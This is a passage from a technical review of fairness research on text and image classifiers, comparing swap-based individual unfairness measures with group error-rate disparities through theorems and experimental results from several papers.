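Barach's results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that the individual changes add up to "reproduce" the group disparity. In a model trained on US census data to predict high incomes, the mean change differed between men and women by 15.4 points on the score scale, and the share of favourable predictions differed by 17.0 percentage points. In a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the mean change differed between white and African-American defendants by only 1.2 points, but the share of favourable predictions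 differed by 27.2 percentage points. Most of the COMPAS disparity must come from features that the audit did not change, such as prior offences.

Barach tried to repair the models by reversing every decision that depended on a protected feature. In the census model, this raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.078 to 0.449, still below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. In the COMPAS model, the ratio for race rose only from 0.645 to 0.703. Barach attributes the shortfall to "merit" features that correlate with the protected ones. Context plays the same role in a text.

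### Groups that appear in different contexts

Garg and colleagues describe, in abstract terms, the extreme case in which two identity terms never appear in the same kind of text. For example, every comment about group $a$ might concern sport and every comment about group $b$ might concern politics.

One classifier labels all of these comments correctly but mislabels every text about $a$ in politics or $b$ in sport. It satisfies equalized odds because it makes no errors on either group's real comments, but its decision changes on every swapped pair. A second classifier ignores identity terms, so its average IU is zero. It labels sport comments correctly and politics comments incorrectly, so its false positive rates are 0% for $a$ and 100% for $b$.

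Real contexts overlap, so real classifiers fall somewhere between these extremes. Dwork and colleagues prove how the amount of overlap limits the gap. Their theorem concerns classifiers that satisfy the Lipschitz condition, which allows two people's chances of an outcome to differ by no more than the distance between them. For two groups $S$ and $T$, let $\mathrm{bias}(S,T)$ be the largest difference in the rate of an outcome that any such classifier can produce. Then

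$$\mathrm{bias}(S,T) \le d_{\mathrm{EM}}(S,T)$$

and the two sides are equal if no two people are more than 1 apart.

The right-hand side is the earthmover distance. If each group is a pile of earth spread over the space of possible people, this is the least average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. The proof pairs each member of $S$ with a member of $T$. The classifier's treatment of the two members of a pair can differ by at most the distance between them, so the groups' rates can differ by at most the average distance across pairs. The pairing with the smallest average distance gives the tightest limit.

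An example from Dwork and colleagues shows how large the gap can be. A lender's customers form two clusters, one with low credit scores and one with high. For the purpose of a loan, the distance between two people can be treated as 0 if they are in the same cluster and 1 if they are not. The low cluster contains 90% of group $S$ and 10% of group $T$. Matching the groups requires moving 80% of $S$ across a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.8. A lender that shows its better offer only to the high cluster treats similar people identically, but shows the offer to 10% of $S$ and 90% of $T$.

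The theorem guarantees approximate parity for every Lipschitz classifier only when the groups are close together. When they are far apart, the gap between their outcomes can be large but doesn't have to be. For example, a classifier that gives everyone the same outcome has no gap.

Swapped texts fit this theorem if the distance is 0 between a text and its swapped version and 1 between any other two texts. The earthmover distance is then the share of texts about $a$ that an evaluator cannot pair with identical texts about $b$ after the swap. If 70% can be paired, the mean scores can differ by at most 0.30. Changing one word in a real comment almost never produces another real comment, so for natural text the distance is close to 1 and the theorem allows almost any gap between the mean scores. If a test set puts every group into the same sentences, the distance is 0, and equal treatment of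 swapped pairs guarantees equal mean scores.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives another way to see why the two measures differ, by treating each kind of fairness as stability under a particular change to the data. Individual fairness is stability when each input changes slightly. Demographic parity is stability when the inputs stay the same but the proportions of the groups change. In the example with means of 0.30 and 0.18, a website's average score would rise by 0.12 if its comments went from being only about $b$ to only about $a$. Rewriting the comments about $a$ to mention $b$ instead would lower their average by only 0.02, because they would keep their original context, while new comments bring their own.

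### Why a group repair can create individual unfairness

A developer who finds a gap between groups may correct it directly, for example by setting a different threshold for each group. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that when the original predictions depend on the group, any adjustment that removes this dependence must use group membership. Similar people from different groups can then receive different decisions.

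Suppose a website flags comments that mention Christians if they score above 0.5, but those that mention Muslims only if they score above 0.6, to equalize the shares it flags. If both versions of a swapped comment score 0.55, the website flags only the one that mentions Christians. The pair's IU is still zero because IU uses the scores, which the thresholds don't change, so only the flip rate would show the difference.

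Dwork and colleagues accept this drawback in some cases. For groups that are far apart, they propose requiring parity between groups, keeping the Lipschitz condition within each group, and relaxing it between groups. Their loan example shows why someone might want this. A lender hostile to $S$ could replace the ordinary offer for the low cluster with an insulting one, which would drive away nearly all of $S$ and keep most of $T$ without treating similar people differently.

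### What the causal theorems assume

Several papers prove that counterfactual fairness does imply a form of group fairness under the causal definition of Kusner and colleagues, in which changing a person's group also changes everything that follows from it. In the insurance example, the repaired rule sets premiums by aggressiveness alone. Aggressiveness has the same distribution in every racial group, so every group has the same average premium.

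Kusner and colleagues give a general condition for this result. The observed data must determine the relevant background factors exactly, and any observed variables in the rule must be independent of the group once those factors are known. If the analyst can only estimate the factors, parity need not follow.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that each criterion implies the other. By definition, they say, the background factors in the causal model do not depend on the protected group, so these factors have the same distribution in every group. A counterfactually fair prediction has the same distribution whichever group the analyst assigns to a person. Averaging over the people in each group therefore gives the same distribution of predictions, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they start with any predictor that satisfies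 parity and define its output as the background factor. Changing the group then leaves the prediction unchanged, so the predictor counts as counterfactually fair.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) rejects the claim that the two criteria are equivalent. Silva, who helped define counterfactual fairness, argues that parity describes only group statistics, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns what would happen to an individual. For any predictor that satisfies parity, an adversary can choose a causal model that fits all the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair.

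For example, suppose that half the members of each group get a score of 0.4 and the other half get 0.6, so the groups' distributions are identical. The predictor is fair if each person would keep the same score as a member of the other group. But the group statistics would be the same if changing a person's group turned every 0.4 into 0.6 and every 0.6 into 0.4, in which case every individual's score depends on the group.

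The disagreement is about who chooses the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge an earlier result that parity does not ensure counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance, and say that their own theorem covers the case where they can build it. An auditor cannot choose the causal model to fit the predictor, because what depends on group membership is a matter of fact. Silva is therefore right that passing a parity test does not establish counterfactual fairness. With swapped texts, the evaluator can check directly by running the predictor on both versions and comparing the results.

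In *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues propose that a notion of fairness is individual only if a small, fixed number of cases can prove any violation. One swapped pair with different scores proves a violation of perfect equality under swaps. A handful of comments cannot prove that two false positive rates differ, because other comments could make the rates equal overall.

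The other half of Rosenblatt and Witter's result, that counterfactual fairness implies parity, has firmer support. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for a model of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, provided that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. But the same case shows why the result does not carry over to word swaps. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants, so the university admitted a smaller share of women overall, even though individual departments mostly did not favour men. If sex influences the choice of department, then under the causal definition, changing an applicant's sex can also change the department, and the university fails both parity and counterfactual fairness. Yet a university with even-handed departments would still pass a test that changed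 only the sex stated on the application form, like the insurer in the first section.

Swapping identity terms leaves the context unchanged, so any part of a gap between groups that comes from context remains. The proofs reach parity because their counterfactuals include the differences in context.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that even under the causal definition, the matching group measure depends on how the data became biased. They identify three settings:

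| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and social status both affect who gets a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the predictors | Financial records and group both affect who uses a bank | Calibration |

Calibration requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the true outcome is equally common in every group. The table suggests that raters who wrongly mark harmless comments about gay people as toxic create the first kind of bias. A dataset that includes too many toxic comments about gay people creates the second. As Anthis and Veitch note, a classifier can rarely satisfy all three group measures at once, so an evaluator who picks the wrong one may find a disparity in a counterfactually fair classifier.

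The equivalences also need three assumptions. The link between group and label must be spurious, meaning that neither affects the other. No hidden factor may influence both the group and the rest of the data. And causal effects must not cancel exactly, as they do in the +0.2 and −0.2 example above, where the group measure is zero but the individual measure is large.

### An attribute that the swap leaves alone

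Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, tested the connection on photographs of faces. They used an image editor to change the features that make a face look male or female, and kept only edits that human annotators accepted. This left 230 images based on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The classifier's task was to recognize blond hair.

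Their "counterfactual disparity" is the flip rate. Their equalized-odds gap is the largest difference in the chance of a given answer between men and women with the same true hair colour. Counterfactual pairing, one of the training methods, penalizes the network for representing a photograph and its edited version differently, much as Garg and colleagues penalized differences in logits. It cut the flip rate from 10.26% to 2.53%, while the equalized-odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points.

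The rise may be due to chance, since the gap's standard deviation across four training runs was 5.57 points for the ordinary network and 1.71 for the network with pairing. The stronger finding is that removing three quarters of the flips did not reduce a very large group gap. A smaller test on another collection of faces, with smiling as the label, gave a similar result. Pairing cut the flip rate from 18.06% to 9.20%, while the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points.

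Jung and colleagues explain this with a theorem about an attribute $G$ that correlates with the sensitive attribute but is not an effect of it. Hair length is their example. It correlates with sex, but a beard or a jawline does not cause it, and the edits were meant to leave it alone. Let $u$ stand for the parts of an image that reflect the true label, and $v$ and $v'$ for two possible versions of the parts that reflect $G$. For a counterfactually fair classifier with prediction $\hat Y$, true label $Y$ and sensitive attribute $A$,

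$$\left|P(\hat Y{=}y' \mid A{=}0, Y{=}y) - P(\hat Y{=}y' \mid A{=}1, Y{=}y)\right| \le \sum_u P(u \mid Y{=}y)\, \max_{v,v'} \left|P(\hat Y{=}y' \mid u,v) - P(\hat Y{=}y' \mid u,v')\right|$$

The left side is the group gap, and the right side measures how much the prediction could change if only $G$ changed. If a classifier's predictions don't depend on hair length, its gap must be zero. A strong dependence allows a large gap but, under the theorem, doesn't guarantee one.

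To check the explanation, they edited hair length in a further set of photographs and counted flips again:

| Training method | Flip rate, sex edited | Flip rate, hair length edited | Equalized-odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.26% | 15.27% | 47.10 | 95.53% |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53% | 20.37% | 51.01 | 94.10% |
| Jung and colleagues' method | 4.44% | 10.85% | 13.23 | 93.08% |

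Pairing made the network less sensitive to sex but more sensitive to hair length. Jung and colleagues suggest that a network which can no longer use one easy clue relies more on another. Their own method trains a new network so that its output for both versions of a photograph matches the average output of an ordinary network. This reduced all three measures of unfairness but lowered accuracy by about two and a half points.

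They also built an artificial test in which they set the correlation themselves. They added two kinds of visual distortion to images, one serving as the sensitive attribute and the other as $G$. Pairing kept the flip rate low throughout, but the group gap grew as the correlation became stronger. This test is better evidence for the mechanism than the face images are, because only the correlation varied.

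When an evaluator swaps only the names of religions in a text, words such as "temple" and "church" stay the same and can still indicate religion, much like hair length in the face experiments. Training a classifier to give swapped pairs equal scores might therefore make it rely more on these words. The face experiments make this plausible, but only measurements on text classifiers can show how often it happens.

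Jung and colleagues are less convincing about the reverse direction. They say that methods designed to reduce group gaps had little effect on the flip rate, and infer that causal effects may cancel in their data. On the smiling task, one such method cut the gap from 7.66 to 2.15 but the flip rate only from 18.06% to 16.07%, which supports their claim. But on the blond-hair task, reweighting the training examples roughly halved both, cutting the gap from 47.10 to 24.21 and the flip rate from 10.26% to 5.50%.

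### Gerrymandering individual fairness

The classifiers in the examples so far satisfy an individual standard but disadvantage a group by accident. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (Räz, 2023) shows that someone could do this on purpose. Its argument reverses Dwork and colleagues' criticism of group parity, which was that a decision-maker can meet it while treating individuals badly.

One of his methods compresses part of the score range. Suppose an employer scores job applicants from 0 to 1, and 60 of 100 applicants from group $a$ score 0.5 while the other 40 score 0.3. In group $b$, 20 score 0.5 and 80 score 0.3. The employer now lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, and subtracts 0.1 from any higher score. No two applicants' scores end up further apart than before, so a scoring system that satisfied the Lipschitz condition still does. But the mean score falls by 0.06 in group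 $a$ and by only 0.02 in group $b$.

The employer can also reverse the order of scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so that 0.5 stays the same and 0.6 becomes 0.4, and lower all higher scores by 0.2. Again, no two scores end up farther apart than before, but the better applicants in that range now rank below the worse ones. If group $a$ is concentrated between 0.5 and 0.6, the employer will pick its weaker candidates and may later cite their performance as a reason to hire fewer people from the group.

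Both methods also work on swapped texts. Neither can increase the score difference within any swapped pair, so the swap gap cannot rise even when one group's mean score moves more than the other's. Räz acknowledges that the methods need a range of scores in which one group is over-represented, that they affect members of other groups in that range, and that they usually reduce accuracy somewhat. If the groups have similar score distributions, there is little room to move one group's mean more than the other's.

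Räz's other route is to choose the distance. If the data are detailed enough to tell everyone apart, and the distance between any two different people is 1, then no one is similar to anyone else, so every classifier satisfies the condition.

Räz attributes to Dwork and colleagues the reply that the point of the definition is to choose the distance through public debate. This answers the second route, since nobody would defend a distance that makes all people equally different. Squeezing and folding preserve the Lipschitz condition under any distance, so the reply does not by itself answer them. A good distance helps against them only if it also places the two groups close together, because the earthmover theorem then limits the gap that any manipulation can open.

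Dwork and colleagues consider adjusting the distance for this purpose. They suggest that if one group has had fewer opportunities, its strongest members may deserve comparison with the strongest members of the other group, even when their records look weaker. But the distance then already includes the judgement that the groups should fare equally, and the Lipschitz condition only enforces it.

The vocabulary of the swap measure determines the distance between texts. The measure constrains only swapped pairs, so for all other pairs it comes close to Räz's empty case. Adding "church" and "temple" to the vocabulary would pair more texts about the two religions and tighten the limit on the group gap. No word list can do this when the groups' texts differ in subject matter, for example when one group appears mostly in comments about war. Räz's conclusion that parity is a separate requirement therefore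 applies here too, and anyone who wants parity has to test for it separately.

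## Experiments that measure individual and group unfairness on the same models

Making a classifier less sensitive to identity terms may or may not shrink the gaps between groups, because those gaps also depend on the other words in the texts. Researchers can test this directly by training several versions of a classifier and measuring both individual and group unfairness for each one.

### A trade-off in early toxicity classifiers

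Garg and colleagues did this in 2018 with convolutional neural networks, which read text in short runs of words. They trained the networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and measured unfairness on comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They compared an ordinary network with three remedies, each based on a list of 35 identity terms:

- Blindness replaces every listed term with one placeholder.
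- Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments and gives each copy the label of the original.
- Logit pairing penalizes differences in logits within swapped pairs, with a weight that sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. For the group measures, they compared error rates between comments that contain one identity term and comments that contain another, then averaged the differences over all pairs of terms. They reported gaps in true negative and true positive rates, which equal the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

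| Model | Swap gap, harmless comments | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Logit pairing, weight 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Logit pairing, weight 1 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Logit pairing, weight 5 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |

The papers discussed here do not report correlations between individual and group unfairness across models, so the correlations below are new calculations from their published tables. They are Spearman correlations, which compare only how the measures rank the models. A value of +1 means two measures rank the models identically, and −1 means one ranking is the reverse of the other.

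Across these six models, the swap gap correlates positively with the false positive gap (+0.90) and negatively with the false negative gap (−0.83). Models whose predictions change least when identity terms are swapped tend to wrongly flag harmless comments at more similar rates across groups, but miss toxic comments at less similar rates. The negative correlation also appears when the swap gap is measured on toxic comments (−0.94), so it is not due to measuring the gap only on harmless ones.

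The exact figures deserve little weight because the table covers only six models, and three of them use the same method at different strengths. The models fall into two clusters. The three with a swap gap below 0.01 have the smallest false positive gaps and the largest false negative gaps. Weak logit pairing avoids this trade-off, since it halves the swap gap and slightly reduces both group gaps.

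An error analysis suggests why the strong remedies miss more toxic comments. Garg and colleagues compared the network with the strongest pairing to the ordinary one on toxic comments that contain identity terms. The paired network missed 83 comments that the ordinary network caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary network missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83, and none of the 20, belonged to asymmetric pairs, in which the identity term is part of what makes the comment an insult. A network that ignores the term loses that evidence. If some groups are the target of more insults of this kind, they will lose more protection than others.

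That explains at most a third of the new misses. Another possible cause is the overall error level. The remedies that reduced the swap gap also made the networks flag fewer comments with identity terms, whether harmless or toxic. When false positives become rare in every group, their rates can't differ much between groups, while miss rates can differ more as misses become more common. The group gaps in false positives and misses could therefore move in opposite directions even if the remedy had the same effect on every group.

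### Hate speech classifiers and their debiasing methods

Wang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on two datasets, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. Both come from the same commenting platform, so the Jigsaw test is closer to a smaller repetition than to an independent test. The Civil Comments tests have 2,000 comments per group for race and gender and 1,000 per group for religion. The Jigsaw tests have 400 per group for race, 800 for gender and 200 for religion.

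Some of the classifiers are BERT and RoBERTa, language models that the researchers trained further on labeled comments, either for one type of bias at a time or for race, gender and religion together. The others are Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, chatbot-style models that the researchers prompted without further training.

For BERT and RoBERTa, the researchers compared ordinary training with six debiasing methods:

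- Group balance uses equal numbers of training comments about each group.
- Group-class balance also equalizes the mix of toxic and harmless comments.
- Counterfactual data augmentation is the same method as the augmentation described above.
- Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training.
- Attention entropy discourages the network from concentrating on a few words.
- Causal debias tries to separate features that determine the label from features that merely accompany it.

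The experiments used a plain prompt and three alternatives for the prompted models. One added labeled examples, another asked the model to imagine a world without bias, and a third told it not to rely on stereotypes.

Augmentation was the most reliable way to lower average IU, and it worked for every trained model, type of bias and dataset. For race, it cut BERT's average IU on Civil Comments from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points. But the same model's false negative disparity rose from 10.04 to 18.45 points, its false positive disparity rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.8%. A developer who looked only at average IU would choose the augmented model, which had the largest disparities in both error rates among the seven BERT models.

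The seven models as a group give less clear results. These are the correlations between average IU and each disparity on Civil Comments:

| | False negative disparity | False positive disparity | Accuracy disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −0.64 | −0.11 | −0.54 |
| Gender | +0.07 | −0.50 | −0.29 |
| Religion | −0.14 | +0.75 | +0.14 |

With seven models, a correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the nine correlations reaches that, and five are below 0.3 in absolute value. On this evidence, average IU is a poor predictor of which BERT model has the smallest group disparities.

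The disparities for religion look far larger than those for race. For ordinary BERT, the accuracy disparity is 18.07 points for religion and 2.05 for race. Part of the difference comes from summing over three groups for religion. This sum is between one and four thirds times the largest gap between any two groups, depending on where the middle group falls. The largest gap for religion is therefore between 13.6 and 18.1 points, which is still much more than 2.05.

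The problem grows with the number of groups. With thirteen groups, the same sum can be more than six times the largest gap. Czarnowska and colleagues found this flaw in two widely used measures of error-rate differences, and dividing by the number of groups gave much lower values. The flaw does not affect the correlations above, because each correlation compares models on the same set of groups.

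### The reliability of the group measures

A weak correlation can mean that two measures capture different things, or that one of them is mostly noise. Wang and colleagues ran a test that helps to separate these explanations, although they designed it to find out whether a developer could pick the fairest model with a small validation set, a sample kept apart from the final test data. They computed each model's average IU on the validation comments and checked whether it predicted the order of the models on the test comments.

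Individual unfairness on the validation set predicted the ranking on the test set very well, with a rank correlation of 1 for the prompted models. Each ranking had only four prompts, but the result held on average over three random validation sets. For the group disparities, the validation results predicted the test results no better than chance. If a measure can't reproduce its own ranking on new comments, no other measure is likely to match that ranking either.

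A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a validation set has 500 comments about each of two groups, a quarter of them are toxic, and the classifier misses half of the toxic ones. Each group's false negative rate then depends on only 125 comments and has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The difference between the groups has a standard error of about 6.3 points. Six of the seven BERT models have false negative disparities for race between 7.98 and 11.71, so sampling error could easily change their order. The problem is somewhat smaller than this calculation suggests, because all the models classify the same comments and share some of the error.

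Average IU is much more precise because it uses all 1,000 comments, including the harmless ones, and compares each comment with its own swapped version, so differences between comments matter less. If IU has a standard deviation of 5 points across comments, the standard error of the average is about 0.16 points. Average IU ranges from 0.50 to 4.43 across the seven BERT models.

This precision makes average IU convenient for choosing between models, but it is not evidence that average IU measures what matters to the groups. A developer can rank models very consistently by average IU and still learn little about the models' error rates.

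### Patterns that noise does not explain

Two of the nine results for BERT recur across sets of models more often than random noise would be expected to produce. The table below gives the correlations of average IU with the false negative disparity for race and with the false positive disparity for religion, for each set of seven trained models.

| Models | Race, Civil Comments | Race, Jigsaw | Religion, Civil Comments | Religion, Jigsaw |
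|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.64 | +0.11 | +0.75 | +0.46 |
| BERT, all bias types | −0.86 | −0.07 | +0.46 | +0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.71 | −0.61 | +0.31 | −0.29 |
| RoBERTa, all bias types | −0.96 | −0.32 | +0.93 | +0.64 |

These were the two strongest of the nine correlations in the first row, so their size in that row is partly a result of selecting the strongest. The other rows are a better check, though not an independent one, because all four sets of models classify the same comments. For race, all four correlations on Civil Comments are negative. Leaving out the augmented models weakens them to between −0.43 and −0.94, but all four stay negative. The pattern mostly disappears on Jigsaw, whose test for race is a fifth as large. For religion, seven of the eight correlations are positive.

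The effect of augmentation is more consistent still. On Civil Comments, it changed the measures as follows:

| Models | Race, average IU | Race, false positive disparity | Race, false negative disparity | Religion, false positive disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 3.17 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 5.88 | 10.04 → 18.45 | 5.77 → 5.67 |
| BERT, all bias types | 3.99 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 6.38 | 8.44 → 20.35 | 6.24 → 4.70 |
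| RoBERTa | 2.56 → 0.82 | 2.84 → 6.37 | 15.46 → 15.91 | 6.59 → 4.10 |
| RoBERTa, all bias types | 4.14 → 1.13 | 2.24 → 5.93 | 13.55 → 18.80 | 9.50 → 6.33 |

The method seems to widen the false positive disparity for race and narrow it for religion. The disparity for race rose in all four cases here and in all four on Jigsaw. The disparity for religion fell in all four cases here and in three of the four on Jigsaw.

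Splitting a group gap into a term effect and a context difference offers an explanation. If the identity term and the other words push a group's scores in the same direction, removing the term effect narrows the gap, which may be what happens with religion. If they push in opposite directions, the term effect offsets part of the context difference, so removing it widens the gap. Before augmentation, the false positive disparities for race range from 0.02 to 2.84. Afterwards, all four are around 6 and within half a point of each other, as expected if augmentation exposed a context difference that is similar for every model.

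The numbers fit this account only loosely. With two groups, average IU equals the flip rate averaged over all thresholds, so BERT's 3.17 points mean that the identity terms change about 3% of decisions on average. To hide a gap of more than 5 points, they would have to change a larger share of decisions on harmless comments at the threshold in use, nearly all in the same direction. That is possible, but retraining may also have made the model rely more on context. Jung and colleagues saw a similar shift with photographs, where a network trained to ignore sex became more sensitive to hair length.

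Researchers could test which explanation is right by taking harmless comments about each racial group, rewriting them all to contain the same group's terms, and comparing the original BERT model's false positive rates on the two sets. A gap of about 6 points would mean the context difference existed before augmentation, while a gap near zero would mean augmentation created it. Wang and colleagues report only absolute disparities on the original comments, which do not show which group has the higher error rate.

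### When fairer prompts also make a model more accurate

Instructing the models not to rely on stereotypes lowered average IU for every model, type of bias and dataset, and in some cases it also lowered group unfairness. On Civil Comments, it cut Llama's average IU for religion from 3.83 to 1.71 and its false positive disparity, a measure of group unfairness, from 36.81 to 7.00. For Qwen3-4B, the disparity fell from 21.07 to 4.67.

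However, these models already flagged far too many harmless comments with the plain prompt. Qwen3-8B's false positive disparity for religion was 42.05 with that prompt, so its false positive rates for two of the religions must have differed by at least 31.5 points. This means it wrongly flagged at least 31.5% of the harmless comments about one of them. Any prompt that makes such a model flag fewer comments can shrink the disparity, even if it doesn't change how the model reacts to identity terms.

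When the researchers added labeled examples to Qwen3-8B's prompt, its accuracy on comments about religion rose from 66.3% to 77.5%, and its false positive disparity, a measure of group unfairness, fell from 42.05 to 29.51. But its average individual unfairness (IU) rose from 4.74 to 5.96.

The instruction not to rely on stereotypes increased the false negative disparity for gender in all three models on Civil Comments, from 1.03 to 6.35 points in Llama's case. But average IU for gender fell in all three.

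### Training that reduced both

Yurochkin and Sun report the clearest improvement in both kinds of fairness. Their method, SenSeI, first learns a distance between texts that ignores the differences between swapped versions. During training, it searches for the nearby input that changes the model's output most, and penalizes that change. Logit pairing uses a randomly chosen swap instead. Yurochkin and Sun compared both methods with ordinary training on classifying toxic comments and predicting occupations from biographies, and repeated each experiment ten times.

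| Task and method | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, ordinary | 0.807 | 0.621 | 0.081 |
| Toxicity, logit pairing | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.056 |
| Toxicity, SenSeI | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.052 |
| Occupation, ordinary | 0.842 | 0.942 | 0.120 |
| Occupation, logit pairing | 0.841 | 0.974 | 0.087 |
| Occupation, SenSeI | 0.843 | 0.977 | 0.086 |

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class, so the most common class does not dominate. The group gap for toxicity is the standard deviation of accuracy across nine groups. For occupations, it is the typical difference between the shares of men and women whose occupation the model predicts correctly. Both methods reduced the gap on both tasks, but lowered accuracy slightly for toxicity and hardly at all for occupations.

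The toxicity results are compatible with those of Garg and colleagues, who also used logit pairing. Garg and colleagues saw the false positive gap fall and the false negative gap rise, while Yurochkin and Sun measured accuracy, which combines the two errors. Harmless comments usually far outnumber toxic ones, so a smaller false positive gap can make accuracy more equal even as the false negative gap grows. Yurochkin and Sun also report the spread of balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight. It fell by less, from 0.044 to 0.035 with SenSeI. They do not report the two error rates separately, so their models could have the same trade-off.

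The occupation results are stronger evidence because the group gap there is a difference in true positive rates, the same kind of gap that widened in Garg and colleagues' experiments. The results may differ because changing "he" to "she" rarely alters which occupation a biography describes, so asymmetric pairs should be uncommon, and because a model that predicts "nurse" from the word "she" makes errors caused directly by that word. Even so, more than 70% of the gap remained after SenSeI had made predictions almost fully consistent. This may be because men and women in the same occupation describe their work differently, and swapping pronouns does not alter the rest of the biography.

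A third experiment makes the effect of context easier to see. Yurochkin and Sun used US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared several methods on the gap between men and women in true positive rates, and on the share of people whose prediction stays the same when race and gender change:

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency for race and gender | Gender gap |
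|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9% | 0.865 | 0.179 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 1.00 | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 0.841 | 0.082 |
| SenSeI | 76.8% | 0.963 | 0.043 |

Projection removes the directions in the data that represent race and gender. It achieved perfect consistency but left about four fifths of the gender gap. Adversarial debiasing trains the model so that a second network cannot recover the group from its output. It cut the gap by more than half, but consistency got slightly worse. SenSeI did well on both measures, but it reduced the group gap by disregarding other features that help to predict gender, as if they were identity terms, and it lost six points of balanced accuracy.

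Wang and colleagues also had some success with a penalty on how much BERT and RoBERTa rely on identity terms. In one version for race, BERT's false negative disparity fell from 8.85 to 2.14 and its average IU from 3.64 to 2.98. But the researchers chose the penalty's strength separately for each measure. These two results have different accuracies, so they come from different settings and don't establish that a single model improved on both measures. The false positive disparity rose from 1.04 to 3.34 even at the setting chosen to minimize it.

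### Agreement that comes from the test set

*Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* reports some of the closest agreement between individual and group measures. It starts with BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and produces four new models by adding comments with swapped identity terms to the training data, using a different method to write the comments for each model. Two methods used a language model to rewrite comments, one replaced terms using a dictionary sorted by category and grammar, and one kept only swaps that a language model rated at least as likely as the original sentence.

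All four models had a smaller average swap gap, demographic parity gap and equalized-odds gap than the original. The last method reduced all three the most, from 0.24 to 0.10, from 0.38 to 0.06 and from 0.53 to 0.11 respectively. Across the five models, the average swap gap has a correlation of +0.90 with each of the two group gaps. This is not significant at the 5% level, because with so few models only a perfect correlation would be.

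The test's design makes some agreement between the individual and group measures almost inevitable. Instead of using real comments, the researchers inserted each of 85 identity terms into the same 34 short phrases, such as "hug" or "destroy" followed by the term. Every group therefore appears in identical contexts, and under that condition the earthmover theorem guarantees that equal treatment of swapped pairs implies equal treatment of groups. The result is a useful check on the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real comments.

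The study's groups are also unusual because they are whole categories of terms, such as religion, age and nationality. The study compared seven of these categories with one another, so its group gaps measure, for example, whether the model flags phrases about religion more often than phrases about age. A model could treat Muslims and Christians very differently and still show no gap if it flagged phrases about the two religions, taken together, at the same rate as phrases in the other categories.

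The averages hide a rise in the swap gap on toxic phrases, from 0.11 to between 0.20 and 0.32. On harmless phrases, the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.011 or less in every new model. The researchers call the rise counterintuitive and suggest that unrealistic swaps added noise to the training data. The pattern resembles that in Garg and colleagues' networks, where stronger remedies made the treatment of harmless comments more equal but that of toxic comments less equal. The equalized-odds gap can hide such a change because researchers usually report the larger of the two differences in error rates, which can shrink while the smaller one grows.

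### Differences between the measures themselves

Czarnowska and colleagues used the same kind of test set to compare the fairness measures themselves. They trained RoBERTa to recognize the sentiment of a sentence and the names in it. For sentiment, they used 60 sentence templates for each of seven attributes, including gender, religion and disability. Since the templates were the same for every group, any disagreement between two measures had to come from how each one turns the model's outputs into a number.

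The results differed most depending on which quantity a measure compares. For the term "cis", which describes people whose gender matches the sex recorded at their birth, the false negative measure showed a marked bias and the false positive measure showed none, because the model behaved differently only on positive sentences. For some groups, measures based on probabilities also detected differences too small to change any decision.

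These results suggest comparing the swap gap for harmless comments with the false positive gap, and the swap gap for toxic comments with the false negative gap. Wang and colleagues' average IU combines both kinds of comment, which could weaken its correlation with either error rate. But matching the comments does not guarantee that the measures agree. For Garg and colleagues' toxic comments, the correlation was −0.94.

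The threshold is another source of disagreement. Borkan and colleagues propose a group measure that doesn't use one. It measures how far from one half the chance is that a random toxic comment about a group scores higher than a random toxic comment from the rest of the data. The same calculation for harmless comments gives a second number. Both numbers are based on scores, like IU, and both show the direction of the bias. Neither Garg and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report them, so there is no comparison of individual and group unfairness on the same kind of output for the trained classifiers.

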